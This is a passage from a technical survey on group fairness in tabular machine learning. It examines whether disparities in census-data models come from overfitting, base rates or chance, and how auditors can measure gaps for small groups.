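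Maity and colleagues derived a formula for the minority's expected squared error when the numbers of rows, features and neurons are all very large and in fixed proportions. They plotted it for different majority shares and angles between the two groups' weights. An angle below 90° means that, on the whole, the features push the outcome in the same direction in both groups, and at 180° every feature has the opposite effect. As the number of neurons grew beyond the number of rows, the minority's error fell or stayed level in every case. Training error is zero throughout this range, so the minority's gap between training and test error followed the same pattern. The trend covers only models in this range, so it doesn't show that any of them would beat a well-chosen smaller model.

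This seems to contradict Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, whose larger networks did worse on the worst-off group. Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups extra weight in training and studied classification with a shortcut that worked for the majority and misled on the minority, whereas Maity and colleagues used ordinary training and mainly studied regression. When Maity and colleagues simulated classification, a larger model helped the minority if the angle was below 90° and hurt it if the angle was above 90°. A misleading shortcut resembles the case above 90°, because the same feature predicts opposite answers in the two groups. Maity and colleagues' result also doesn't hold for plain linear models, where extra size made predictions for the minority worse when the outcomes contained little noise.

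They warn practitioners not to treat a larger model as a remedy. When the groups' weights were far apart, discarding majority rows until the groups were equal in size reduced the minority's error much more, but when the weights were similar, it could do slightly worse than using all the data. The theory also fits ACSIncome poorly, because it assumes that the number of features grows in proportion to the number of rows, and ACSIncome has few features and very many rows.

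### Rare cases in census tables

Feldman's argument depends on two conditions: some types are rare but recur, and the label on one case usually predicts the label on the next case of that type. Census tables may not meet either condition. Feldman shows that when every type is either common or extremely rare, not fitting single rows barely reduces accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorisation can be harmful when labels are noisy and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

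In the worked example, everyone of a given type had the same outcome. In a census table, two people with identical features often have different incomes. Suppose the model's usual prediction for a type is wrong for a share w of its members. If the model copies the outcome of one training row instead, as a fully grown tree does, its error is 2w(1 − w). Copying is better only if w is more than one half:

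| Error with the usual prediction | Error when copying one row | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | −48 points |
| 10% | 18% | +8 points |

If a model can't tell people of these two types apart, copying helps overall only when more than one in seven of them belong to the badly predicted type. On Adult, logistic regression misclassifies 8.6% of Black people, so the types it gets wrong more than half the time can make up at most about 17% of the group. Copying single rows could still help some people of those types, such as high earners in an unusual occupation, but it would probably raise the group's overall error.

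A model can fit its training data closely without merely copying it. Random forests, for example, fit nearly every training row, but averaging over many trees can remove much of the harm that overfitting does in a single fully grown tree.

Recent tests on tabular data are less direct than the experiments on images. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trained small networks on four tabular datasets with and without differential privacy. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all four but widened the disparity in error between groups on only two, Adult and COMPAS. The disparity did not widen between men and women in data on bar exam results, or between people with and without vision difficulties in employment data from the American Community Survey. When they chose the training settings specifically for the private model, the extra disparity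 on COMPAS disappeared. On the employment data, the disparity in false positive or false negative rates grew even though the disparity in overall error did not.

Men and women are large groups in these tables, so the results provide little evidence about groups with a few hundred rows. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) is somewhat more relevant. It compares methods for generating artificial versions of American Community Survey tables. All of them reproduced the data less faithfully for Black people, but methods that could represent a wider range of patterns tended to be more faithful and less unequal. This suggests extra capacity can help a smaller group on census data, though the benefit need not come from memorising individual people.

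### When a narrower gap is an improvement

A group's gap can narrow because its test error falls or because its training error rises. In the worked example, the gap narrowed only because the model made more mistakes on the training rows, and the group's test error rose. The same thing happened to the worst-off group when a strong penalty narrowed the waterbird classifier's gap. An auditor should therefore count a narrower gap as an improvement in accuracy for a group only if the group's test error has not risen. A wider gap is acceptable if the group's test error is lower.

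Close fitting can also reduce privacy. In the example, the attacker whom Kulynych and colleagues describe would guess correctly who was in the training data about 57% of the time if the model fitted every row, and 52% if it were prevented from fitting single rows. Preventing this would give the group some privacy but raise its test error by 3.7 points. A developer might reasonably accept that trade-off for medical records but not for a public census table.

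## The view that most unequal error on census data lies outside the gap

Collecting more rows and changing how closely a model fits both address large gaps between training and test error, but ordinary models of census data seldom have large gaps. By the disparity identity, if two groups' gaps are both close to zero, nearly all of the test disparity between them must already be present in their training errors, so something other than overfitting must cause it.

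### Average gaps on Adult

Kulynych and colleagues split Adult at random into two halves, fitted a model to one half and tested it on the other. They did this 200 times for each kind of model, with these average results:

| Model | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.0% | 0.12 points |
| Neural network, 8 neurons | 84.2% | 0.44 points |
| Neural network, 32 neurons | 84.1% | 1.31 points |
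| Private logistic regression, ε = 10 | 83.2% | 0.11 points |
| Private logistic regression, ε = 2 | 80.5% | 0.04 points |
| Private logistic regression, ε = 1 | 78.0% | 0.06 points |

(Smaller values of ε mean stricter privacy.)

Logistic regression misclassifies about 15.8% of its training rows and 16.0% of its test rows, so the gap between them makes up less than 1% of its test error. Even for the 32-neuron network, the gap makes up only about 8%. The gaps grow with the number of coefficients, which is roughly 90 for logistic regression, 750 for the smaller network and 3,000 for the larger one. But each model was trained on more than 22,000 rows, and none came close to fitting them all. Private training had almost no overfitting to remove, and its strictest setting lowered accuracy by 6 points.

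The gaps are small partly because the census tables have many rows and few columns. Kulynych and colleagues also fitted models to 50,000 hospital records from Texas, which had 1,025 columns compared with Adult's 91 (counting each category as its own column). The same three types of ordinary model had gaps of 1.5, 2.8 and 6.9 points on the hospital records. The claim that models barely overfit therefore does not extend to all tabular data.

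### The gap as an attacker's advantage

Kulynych and colleagues measured these gaps because of their link to privacy. The gap equals the best possible advantage of an attacker who must guess whether a person was in the training data after seeing only whether the model classified that person correctly.

The attacker has four possible strategies. The advantage of each is the rate of "in" guesses for people in the training data minus the rate for new people:

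| Strategy | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Always guess "in" | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Always guess "out" | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Guess "in" if the model is right | (1 − training error) − (1 − test error) = gap |
| Guess "in" if the model is wrong | training error − test error = −gap |

An attacker who chooses between these strategies at random gets an average of their advantages, which can't be higher than the best of them, so the best possible advantage is the size of the gap. If half the people were in the training data, the attacker would be right 50.06% of the time for logistic regression on Adult and about 50.7% for the 32-neuron network.

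An attacker who can see the model's probabilities may do much better. For example, a model might classify everyone correctly but give the correct answer a probability of 95% for people in its training data and 90% for new people. Its gap would be zero, yet the attacker could identify every training row. A small gap is therefore good evidence that a model makes mistakes at similar rates on people in its training data and new people, but weak evidence that it protects privacy.

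### Gaps by race on Adult

When Kulynych and colleagues compared race groups, they let the attacker see the model's loss on each person. The attacker guessed that a person was in the training data if the loss was below the average for the training rows of that person's group. The researchers then tested whether the attacker's advantage, averaged across the 200 models, differed between groups.

The groups did not differ significantly under logistic regression, but they differed clearly under both networks. With 32 neurons, the Asian-Pacific Islander and "Other" groups differed from each other and from the remaining three groups at the 1% significance level. With 8 neurons, the Asian-Pacific Islander group differed from the White, Black and American Indian-Eskimo groups, and no other pair differed at that level.

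These tests compare losses, and a model's loss can change between training and test data even when its number of mistakes doesn't. For the two networks, however, Kulynych and colleagues also give each group's test accuracy and its gap in accuracy, from which the training error follows by subtraction:

| Race group | Training error, 32 neurons | Test error, 32 neurons | Gap, 32 neurons | Gap, 8 neurons |
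|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.5% | 16.6% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Black | 8.2% | 9.6% | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Asian-Pacific Islander | 11.4% | 18.4% | 6.9 points | 2.2 points |
| American Indian-Eskimo | 8.6% | 9.7% | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Other | 6.3% | 11.2% | 4.9 points | 1.5 points |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The figures for White and Black people fit this view very well. The larger network's error is about 7 points higher for White people than for Black people in both training and testing, so an auditor who looked only at the training data would have measured the disparity almost correctly.

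The comparison between White people and Asian-Pacific Islanders is a counterexample. The larger network's error for Asian-Pacific Islanders is 4 points lower than for White people on the training data, but nearly 2 points higher on the test data. The smaller network shows the same reversal, from 1 point lower to 0.8 points higher. An auditor with only training data would have named the wrong group as disadvantaged for both networks.

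Group size can't be the whole explanation, because Adult has about three times as many Asian-Pacific Islanders as American Indian-Eskimo people, yet the gap for Asian-Pacific Islanders is about six times as large. One likely reason is that their incomes are harder to predict, which allows a larger gap under Efron's formula. Another may be country of birth. If many of them come from countries that few other people in the data come from, only a handful of rows determine some of the networks' coefficients. The "Other" group may have a large gap for the same reason.

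### From 50,000 rows to 1.6 million

If disparities in census models came mainly from overfitting or a shortage of examples, a much larger dataset should shrink them. Ding and colleagues checked this in *Retiring Adult* by fitting gradient-boosted trees to their rebuilt version of Adult and to the national version of ACSIncome. They compared true positive rates (100% minus the false negative rate):

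| | Adult, rebuilt (1994) | ACSIncome (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, White people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Disparity | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The model correctly identified a larger share of higher earners in both groups, but the disparity did not shrink. An ordinary boosted-tree model can overfit 1.6 million rows only slightly, so the disparity on its training data is almost certainly nearly the same.

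The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the two datasets come from different surveys, 24 years apart, with different features. The $50,000 threshold is also lower in the income distribution in 2018, and Ding and colleagues found that disparities depend on the threshold. The 11.5 points are uncertain because Adult has so few Black higher earners. The table is therefore poor evidence that the disparity grew. It is still good evidence that a large disparity can persist with 32 times as much data.

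The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives clearer evidence on this point because they varied the number of rows within the Adult dataset. They estimated that disparities between men and women would remain even with unlimited data.

Ding and colleagues explain the result by contrasting census tables with photographs. After researchers showed that commercial face-recognition systems made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women, IBM collected a more diverse training set and reported a tenfold drop in its error for that group. Collecting more diverse data can work for faces because a photograph usually contains enough information to determine the answer, so the irreducible error is close to zero for everyone. A census table rarely does, and adding rows won't help a model predict which of two people with the same recorded features earns more.

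### How the best possible model can be unequal

Irreducible error alone creates a disparity only if it affects groups differently. The second part of Ding and colleagues' argument is that groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that earns more than $50,000. A model is calibrated if its probabilities are right on average, so that 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of earning that much actually do. If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated model can't have equal error rates in both unless it makes no mistakes.

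Suppose the recorded features divide people into only two types. Of the first type, 70% are higher earners, and of the second, 10%. These percentages are the same in groups A and B, but 40% of group A and only 15% of group B belong to the first type. The best possible model predicts "above" for the first type and "below" for the second:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher earners | 34% | 19% |
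| False negative rate | 17.6% | 44.7% |
| False positive rate | 18.2% | 5.6% |
| Overall error | 18% | 13% |

With unlimited data, this model has no gap in either group. It treats people with the same features identically, and its probabilities of 70% and 10% are correct for both groups. Yet it misses a much larger share of group B's higher earners, because more of them belong to the type that usually earns less. Group B also has the lower overall error. Black people and women in Adult likewise have a high false negative rate and a low overall error.

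The developer could equalise the false negative rates, but group B's overall error would rise from 13% to about 54%. To bring group B's false negative rate down to 17.6% with these features, the model would have to predict "above" for about 61% of the group's second type, chosen at random, and nine in ten of those predictions would be wrong. Ding and colleagues conclude that developers have to decide how a model distributes its unavoidable errors rather than wait for a better dataset to settle the question.

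Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, develop this into a general theory. They consider how the best possible model would behave when groups differ in several ways. In the example above, the groups differ only in their mix of features. In other cases, the same features predict different outcomes in each group, or higher earners in one group look different from higher earners in another. In each of these cases, even the best possible model may perform unequally across groups.

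A model will have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups if it does not use group membership and if higher earners have the same mix of features in every group, and lower earners do too. Adding group membership as a feature generally improves predictions but removes this guarantee, so unequal error rates can appear because a model has improved.

Some errors outside the gap are avoidable, because a pooled model can make biased predictions for a small group even when its training and test error there are equal. Suppose only 45% of the first type in group B were higher earners, instead of 70%. If group A is much larger, a pooled model without group membership would still predict "above" for them and be wrong 55% of the time. A model that knew the group would predict "below" and be wrong 45% of the time. An auditor who assumed that all error outside the gap was irreducible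 would miss these 10 percentage points of avoidable error.

### Testing whether features explain a disparity

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check how much of a group's performance reflects its mix of features:

1. Fit a second model that estimates, from a person's features, the probability that they belong to the group.
2. Weight everyone in the test data by that probability, so that the whole population has the same mix of features as the group.
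3. Calculate the original model's weighted error, and subtract it from the group's actual error.

In the two-type example, the population reweighted to match group B has an error of 13%, the same as group B's. The remainder is zero, so the mix of features explains all of the difference.

They applied this to gradient-boosted trees and about 950,000 ACSIncome rows from California. The share of higher earners ranged from 20.0% among Hispanic people to 50.4% among White people, so even an excellent model was likely to have unequal error rates. Adding race and ethnicity to the model improved its predictions only slightly, and the other features explained much of the difference in performance between groups.

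The features explained less on a second task, predicting whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded features but different race or ethnicity often had different chances of having public insurance, so part of the disparity probably came from using one rule for everyone.

Even on ACSIncome, one small group did not fit the pattern. This group, labeled "Other", combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people and had 8,910 rows, less than 1% of the total. The pooled model's probabilities were systematically off for this group. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature did not fix this, but fitting a separate model to the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have fitted the group poorly because the group had relatively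 few rows. A separate model would usually have a larger gap between training and test error, so this may be another case in which a small group does better with a larger gap.

A terrible model can pass the test, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. If a model predicts "below" for everyone, it makes the same mistakes about people with the same features in every group, and the remainder is zero. Passing shows that the model's mistakes depend on features in the same way across groups, but not that a better model would make the same mistakes, and separating the two remains an open problem.

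### Whether more accurate models are more equal

A small gap suggests that most of a model's error comes from noise and bias rather than variance. If bias in older methods caused much of the disparity, more accurate methods should have reduced it. Ding and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that well-tuned tree ensembles were already close to the irreducible error on their datasets, which would leave little accuracy to gain.

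Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are now the most accurate methods on many tabular datasets. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that TabPFN is about 80.8% accurate on ACSIncome, matching Ding and colleagues' boosted trees on the national data. The two figures may come from different samples, so the match is only a rough sign that accuracy on the task has levelled off.

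*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using 120 tasks built from the American Community Survey by combining five outcomes, eight states and three attributes (sex, age and race). On average, two recent foundation models, TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2, were more accurate than logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost and a nearest-neighbour method. They were also among the most unequal on measures that included differences in true and false positive rates, though the older methods were similarly unequal. The more accurate models were therefore no more equal, as we would expect if the disparities come largely from base rates and missing information.

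Kenfack and colleagues then trained a foundation model to reduce disparities between groups. During its training on artificial tables, they treated a random column as the group and penalised the model when that column could be predicted from its internal representation. Different versions of the model reduced the disparities by 32% to 75% relative to TabPFNv2.5, but also reduced accuracy by 2% to 11%. A developer can therefore reduce disparities outside the gap by changing the training objective, usually with some loss of accuracy.

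Results on Adult suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested TabPFN with training sets from 500 rows up to the full dataset. Differences in error rates between groups, averaged over race and sex, rose moderately as the training set grew. But each prediction used a sample of only 5,000 training rows, so the standard version of TabPFN could gain little from training sets larger than that. The result doesn't show what would happen if the model used all of Adult.

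Liu and colleagues also tested whether a biased sample makes disparities worse. From the 500 training rows, they left out 70% of the women who worked long hours and were less likely to report their income. TabPFN's accuracy fell from 86% to 81%, and its disparity in error rates rose from 0.29 to 0.34. Logistic regression's disparity rose from 0.25 to 0.37. This kind of error would also lie largely outside the gap if the developer took the test rows from the same biased sample, because the training and test data would be missing the same people.

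These studies measure disparities on new rows, so they don't directly show how much of each disparity was already present on the training data. Training error is also hard to interpret for a model like TabPFN, which receives the training table as part of its input. To measure it, an auditor would have to request predictions for people whose correct answers are already in that table. The model might copy those answers, and its training error would then be a poor guide to its errors on other people.

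### What an average can hide

Critics can reply that the view's best evidence is averages over large populations, which small groups hardly affect. In the 32-neuron network on Adult, Asian-Pacific Islanders and the "Other" group had by far the largest gaps, but they make up only 3.7% of the data and contribute about 0.24 points of the overall 1.31-point gap. If their gaps had doubled, the overall gap would still have been below 1.6 points.

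National data can hide small states in the same way. Naidu's small gaps came from networks trained on 35,000 rows from three large states. Kliachkin and colleagues used 14,333 training rows from Oklahoma, and their network had an overall gap of 2.3 points under ordinary training. The networks differed in other ways, so the number of rows may not explain all of the difference in gaps. But if 2% of Oklahoma's training rows came from one group and a fifth of its members were higher earners, the network would have fewer than 60 examples of those higher earners to learn from. Dividing the group by sex would leave even fewer.

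A national model can also fit local conditions poorly. When Ding and colleagues fitted a separate model in each state, overall accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.8%. The difference between the shares of White and Black people predicted to earn more than $50,000 fell slightly, from 17.7 to 16.9 percentage points. The state models were more accurate overall even though each had fewer rows and probably a larger gap between training and test error. Large states dominate these totals, so the smallest states may not have gained.

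Gaps can add to other disadvantages outside the largest census tables. On COMPAS, a much smaller dataset, Naidu found that African-Americans had both a larger gap and worse outcomes from the model's predictions than the comparison group.

The gap between training and test error can also matter on Adult when developers train a model to meet a fairness target. *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (2023) reports that several methods with fairness constraints had small disparities on the Adult training data but did not consistently keep them small on the test data.

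The evidence so far supports the view for large groups and simple models, as with White and Black people in the Adult networks. The evidence for small groups is limited, because few published studies of American Community Survey data give both training and test error for each group, and Naidu's figures cover only broad categories in three populous states. Researchers could supply much of the missing evidence by fitting the same models to many random splits of each of the 255 state and year versions of ACSIncome. The results would show how small a state or group has to be before its gap between training and test error accounts for a substantial part of the disparity.

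## Whether an audit can tell a real gap from chance

The four views imply different results when a developer adds data or strengthens the penalty on model complexity. If a group has too few examples, adding more should shrink its gap and lower its test error. If the model fits its training data too closely, a stronger penalty alone should have the same effect. If fitting the training data closely helps the group, a stronger penalty should narrow the gap but raise the group's test error. If training error makes up most of the group's test error, neither change should affect the test error much. An auditor with one fitted model and one split of the data can't observe the effects of these changes. The auditor has only a training error and a test error for each group, and in a small group chance alone can move the difference between them by several points.

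### The standard error of a gap

When an auditor measures an error rate on n test rows, its standard error is

√[error × (1 − error)/n].

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured error rate and the model's error rate over the whole population. About 95% of measured rates fall within two standard errors of the population rate. The formula for the standard error assumes that the rows are independent and that the model was not trained on them.

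Suppose an auditor splits the Adult dataset into random halves. The test half will contain about 217 of the 435 American Indian-Eskimo rows and about 19,450 White rows. The standard error is about 2 percentage points for the American Indian-Eskimo group if its error rate is 10%, and 0.26 points for the White group if its error rate is 15%.

For a given fitted model, the training error is known exactly, so only the test half adds chance to the gap. An auditor who wants to know what gap the fitting method usually produces must also allow for chance in the training half. If the two halves contribute about equally, the gap's standard error is about √2 times that of the test error. The table uses assumed error rates of 15% for White people and Asian-Pacific Islanders and 10% for the other groups.

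| Race group in Adult | Test rows | Standard error of test error | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19,451 | 0.26 points | 0.36 points |
| Black | 2,114 | 0.65 points | 0.92 points |
| Asian-Pacific Islander | 651 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| American Indian-Eskimo | 217 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Other | 176 | 2.3 points | 3.2 points |

The 32-neuron network described earlier had average gaps of 1.1 points for White people and 1.2 points for American Indian-Eskimo people. In a single split, the gap for White people is about three standard errors, while the gap for American Indian-Eskimo people is less than half a standard error. An auditor using one split could easily measure a gap of −2 or +4 points for American Indian-Eskimo people, and each of the four views could explain one of those figures. The Asian-Pacific Islander gap of 6.9 points is large enough to show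 up in most single splits.

The formula fails when the model makes very few mistakes on a group. If a model gets all 30 of a group's test rows right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true error of 9.5% would get all 30 right one time in twenty.

To test the views against each other, an auditor has to compare two models, such as one with a stronger penalty and one without. Testing both on the same rows makes the comparison more precise, because rows on which the models agree don't affect the difference between their test errors. If the models disagree about 10 of the 217 American Indian-Eskimo people, that difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points (√10/217), compared with 2.9 for two separate test sets. A standard error of 1.5 points is still too large to distinguish a one-point improvement from chance.

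### What repeated splits add

Averaging over many random splits removes much of this noise. For example, a model that ignores its training data might have a gap of 3 points for a small group in one split because the harder cases happened to land in the test half. In other splits those cases land in the training half, so the average gap approaches zero over many splits.

Across the 200 splits of Adult that Kulynych and colleagues used, the overall gap for logistic regression averaged 0.12 points. Its standard deviation between splits was 0.34 points, as the standard error formula predicts, so the gap is expected to be negative in more than a third of splits, even with over 22,000 rows in each half.

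The 200 splits reuse the same data, so they are not independent samples. Two random training halves share about half their rows, and every split uses the same 435 American Indian-Eskimo people. If those people are unusually easy to predict, all 200 splits will make the model look too good for their group. Over many splits, the group's measured test error approaches an average for these 435 people, which still has a standard error of about 1.4 points as an estimate for the population. The gap between training and test error is less affected, because the same people supply both errors across the splits. Dividing the spread between splits by √200 shows only how precisely the auditor has measured this dataset.

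This limits what the significance tests on Adult can show. Kulynych and colleagues use a repeated-measures F-test, which treats each fitted model as a subject measured once for every group and checks whether the groups' averages differ by more than the models' inconsistency would explain. If they do, the researchers compare pairs of groups and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. (Without a correction, ten independent comparisons at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.) The models fitted to Adult were not independent, unlike those fitted to synthetic data, where the researchers drew fresh rows for every model. The significant result for the "Other" group is therefore stronger evidence about the 353 people in the dataset than about the population they came from.

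### How small groups inflate summary measures

Auditors comparing many groups often summarize the results with one number, such as the difference between the highest and lowest error rates. Chance tends to inflate this number, because the highest measured rate is often above that group's true rate and the lowest is often below. If two groups each have 217 test rows and a true error of 10%, the absolute difference between their measured errors will average 2.3 percentage points.

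Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries, most of them in use in research or in auditing software, and found that all six overstate the spread between groups. For the variance between groups they give an exact expression:

Expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors.

If all five race groups in Adult had a true error of 10%, the measured variance on a half-sized test set would still average 2.2 squared points, a spread of about 1.5 points. More than four fifths of that variance would come from the two smallest groups. The bias also distorts comparisons between attributes. In simulations with 5,000 people divided evenly into groups, a model with identical true performance for everyone looked more unequal across many groups than across a few.

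Their remedy is to subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance, and to report zero if the result is negative. The statistician Cochran introduced this correction in 1954 for a different purpose. It gives a good single estimate but poor intervals when the auditor uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples each group's test rows with replacement and recalculates the measure. Every resample adds its own chance error to the chance error already in the test data, so the noise variance nearly doubles. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each resample, and call the result the double-corrected estimator. They simulated 100 groups with an average of 50 people each and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

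| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then fitted boosted trees to 70% of the Adult dataset and measured how much the true positive rate varied across five race groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which an auditor would read as firm evidence of a disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both.

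This doesn't show that the model finds higher earners equally well in every group. A variance across five race groups weights every group equally, so noise in the three smallest can hide a real disparity between the two largest, White and Black people. Ding and colleagues measured that disparity at 11.5 points on their rebuilt version of the Adult dataset. With about 160 Black higher earners in a 30% test set, 11.5 points would be nearly three standard errors in a direct comparison of the two groups.

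The correction also fails for the smallest groups. Many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult dataset contain one person, whose measured error is either 0% or 100%. The standard error formula then gives zero, so the correction subtracts nothing for the groups whose measured error is most affected by chance.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, give an example of a gap inflated by chance. They predicted 4,591 Americans' opinions about AI, giving each person a set of answers meant to include the true one 90% of the time, and checked how often the set did so in 12 groups defined by race and education. In a typical split of the data, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 13.5 points. When they first averaged each group's rate over 100 splits, the gap was only 5.6 points. Both figures are correct, but most of the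 13.5-point gap is due to chance.

The effect can reverse a conclusion. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a tool that sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise the groups' rates of positive predictions. The eight evaluations measured disparity as the difference between the most and least favoured groups, however small those groups were. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. The American Community Survey test set had 20,000 people, including five Alaska Natives.

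Among 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a large disparity, the tool reduced the disparity in nine. When Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 test rows, the tool reduced it in 13. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data, and counting those data once gives 10 of 11 or 11 of 12. For boosted trees on the census data, the tool had appeared to raise the disparity from 30 points to 37, but without the tiny groups the disparity fell from 30 to 8. On COMPAS, dropping the tiny groups lowered the boosted trees' initial difference in true or false positive rates from 100 points to 29.6. This removed only 8 of 1,235 people from the COMPAS test set and 30 of 20,000 from the census one.

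In a dataset of 395 students, Narla's tool chose its thresholds on the same rows used to train a random forest, which had fitted every one of them. The resulting gap between training and test data caused the disparity between the sexes on the test rows to rise from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the thresholds on rows held out from training, the disparity fell to 0.7 points. If the test set was a fifth of the data, as in the larger datasets, it held about 79 students, and a difference between the sexes would have a standard error of about 11 points. It is therefore more believable that the disparity fell than that it nearly vanished.

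### Testing the method on a model that learned nothing

An auditor can check whether a method of measuring gaps is biased by trying it on a model whose true gaps are known to be zero. Kulynych and colleagues did this with a "training" procedure that returns the same classifier whatever data it receives. That classifier can't overfit, so the true gap is zero for every group, and an estimator whose results are consistently above or below zero is biased.

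One way to estimate how well an attacker could tell a group's training rows from new rows is to find the threshold on the model's loss that best separates the two sets. In any finite sample, some threshold will separate them slightly by chance, and this method always finds it, so it tends to overestimate the attacker's advantage. In a dataset of 2,500 people with groups of 50, 450, 1,000 and 1,000, it estimated an advantage of about 4 points for the group of 50. On other synthetic data, the bias grew steadily as the group shrank from 1,000 people to 25. Two other methods showed no significant bias. One uses the average training loss as the threshold, and the other uses an attack trained on separate models.

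The bias matters less when an auditor compares two models on the same groups, since it should largely cancel. But when an auditor compares a small group with a large one, the bias would create the appearance of a disparity where none exists.

The ordinary gap, test error minus training error, passes this check because its positive and negative chance errors average out. The absolute value of the gap fails, since even for a model with no true gap it would average about 2.3 percentage points in a group the size of American Indian-Eskimo people in the Adult dataset. Counting negative gaps as zero, as Naidu did, would give an average of about 1.1 points.

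### Planning the number of rows

An auditor who can collect new data should work out beforehand how much they need. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total number of rows needed to detect a difference of size τ between two groups:

n = [2.8 × (s₁ + s₂)/τ]².

The 2.8 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. s₁ and s₂ describe how variable the measure is in each group. For an error rate, s is √[error × (1 − error)]. For a true positive rate, s is √[rate × (1 − rate)/h], where h is the group's share of higher earners, because only higher earners' rows count toward that rate. The formula applies when the auditor samples the groups in proportion to s, taking more rows from the group whose results are more variable.

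Singh and colleagues use an income model built on American Community Survey data to show how the number of rows needed to detect a gap depends on the metric and the size of the gap. The model correctly identified 79% of White higher earners and 68% of Black ones, and detecting that 11-point difference takes 1,379 rows. Detecting a 9-point difference in the share of people predicted to be higher earners takes 855, since every row counts towards that share. A 3-point difference in the true negative rate takes 6,540. Detecting the 0.3-point difference in the share of below-threshold predictions that are correct would take 846,671.

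These totals assume that the auditor can choose whom to sample. Only about 7% of the people in the example were Black. If the auditor sampled at random from such a population, the same method would give a total of more than 5,000 for the 11-point difference, instead of 1,379.

The formula implies that detecting a 1-point gap in a single split takes roughly 28,000 of a group's rows, if the group's error is about 10% and its rows are divided equally between training and test data. Adult has only 435 rows for American Indian-Eskimo people. The smallest gap that one split is likely to reveal is 2.8 times the gap's standard error. In Adult, that is about 1 point for White people, 2.6 for Black people and 8.1 for American Indian-Eskimo people.

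Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, what share of a group the model would have to reject before an auditor could conclude that it disadvantages the group. In a simple one-sided test at the 5% level, a group needs at least five members if the model rejects half of the whole population, because the model would reject all four members of a group of four 6% of the time by chance. If the model rejects 80% of the population, the group needs at least 14 members. No prediction for the one Native American in Narla's COMPAS test set could have met this standard.

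### Differences between retrained models

A larger test set measures one model more precisely, but it can't remove the variation between models fitted to different training samples. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this variation for individuals by fitting 101 models to resampled training data. They calculated each test person's self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about that person. If 75 models predict that someone's income is above $50,000 and 26 predict that it is below, two models chosen at random agree 61% of the time.

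With random forests on COMPAS, about half the people had a self-consistency below 70%, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 50%, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which training sample the developer happened to have. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 90%, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models and withheld a prediction whenever self-consistency fell below 75%. On Adult, individual forests averaged 17% error. The combined model had an error of 8% on the people it classified, and the error among those it declined to classify was close to 40%. Disparities between groups became small on all but two of their benchmarks, one of which was Adult. They conclude that earlier research often mistook the quirks of a few fitted models for lasting unfairness, and that cross-validation with a handful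 of models is unreliable.

Cooper and colleagues' warning about relying on a few models is convincing, but their claim that most benchmarks are close to fair needs more caution. They measured disparities only among people for whom the combined model made a prediction, which would exclude almost half of the people in COMPAS with random forests. Their measure may also understate disparities. They list false negative rates on Adult of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 44.8% and 38.8% with the same type of model. Multiplying Chen and colleagues' rates by each sex's share of higher earners gives 4.9% and 11.8%, close to Cooper and colleagues' figures. Those figures therefore probably count missed higher earners as a share of the whole group, which makes women appear better off than men.

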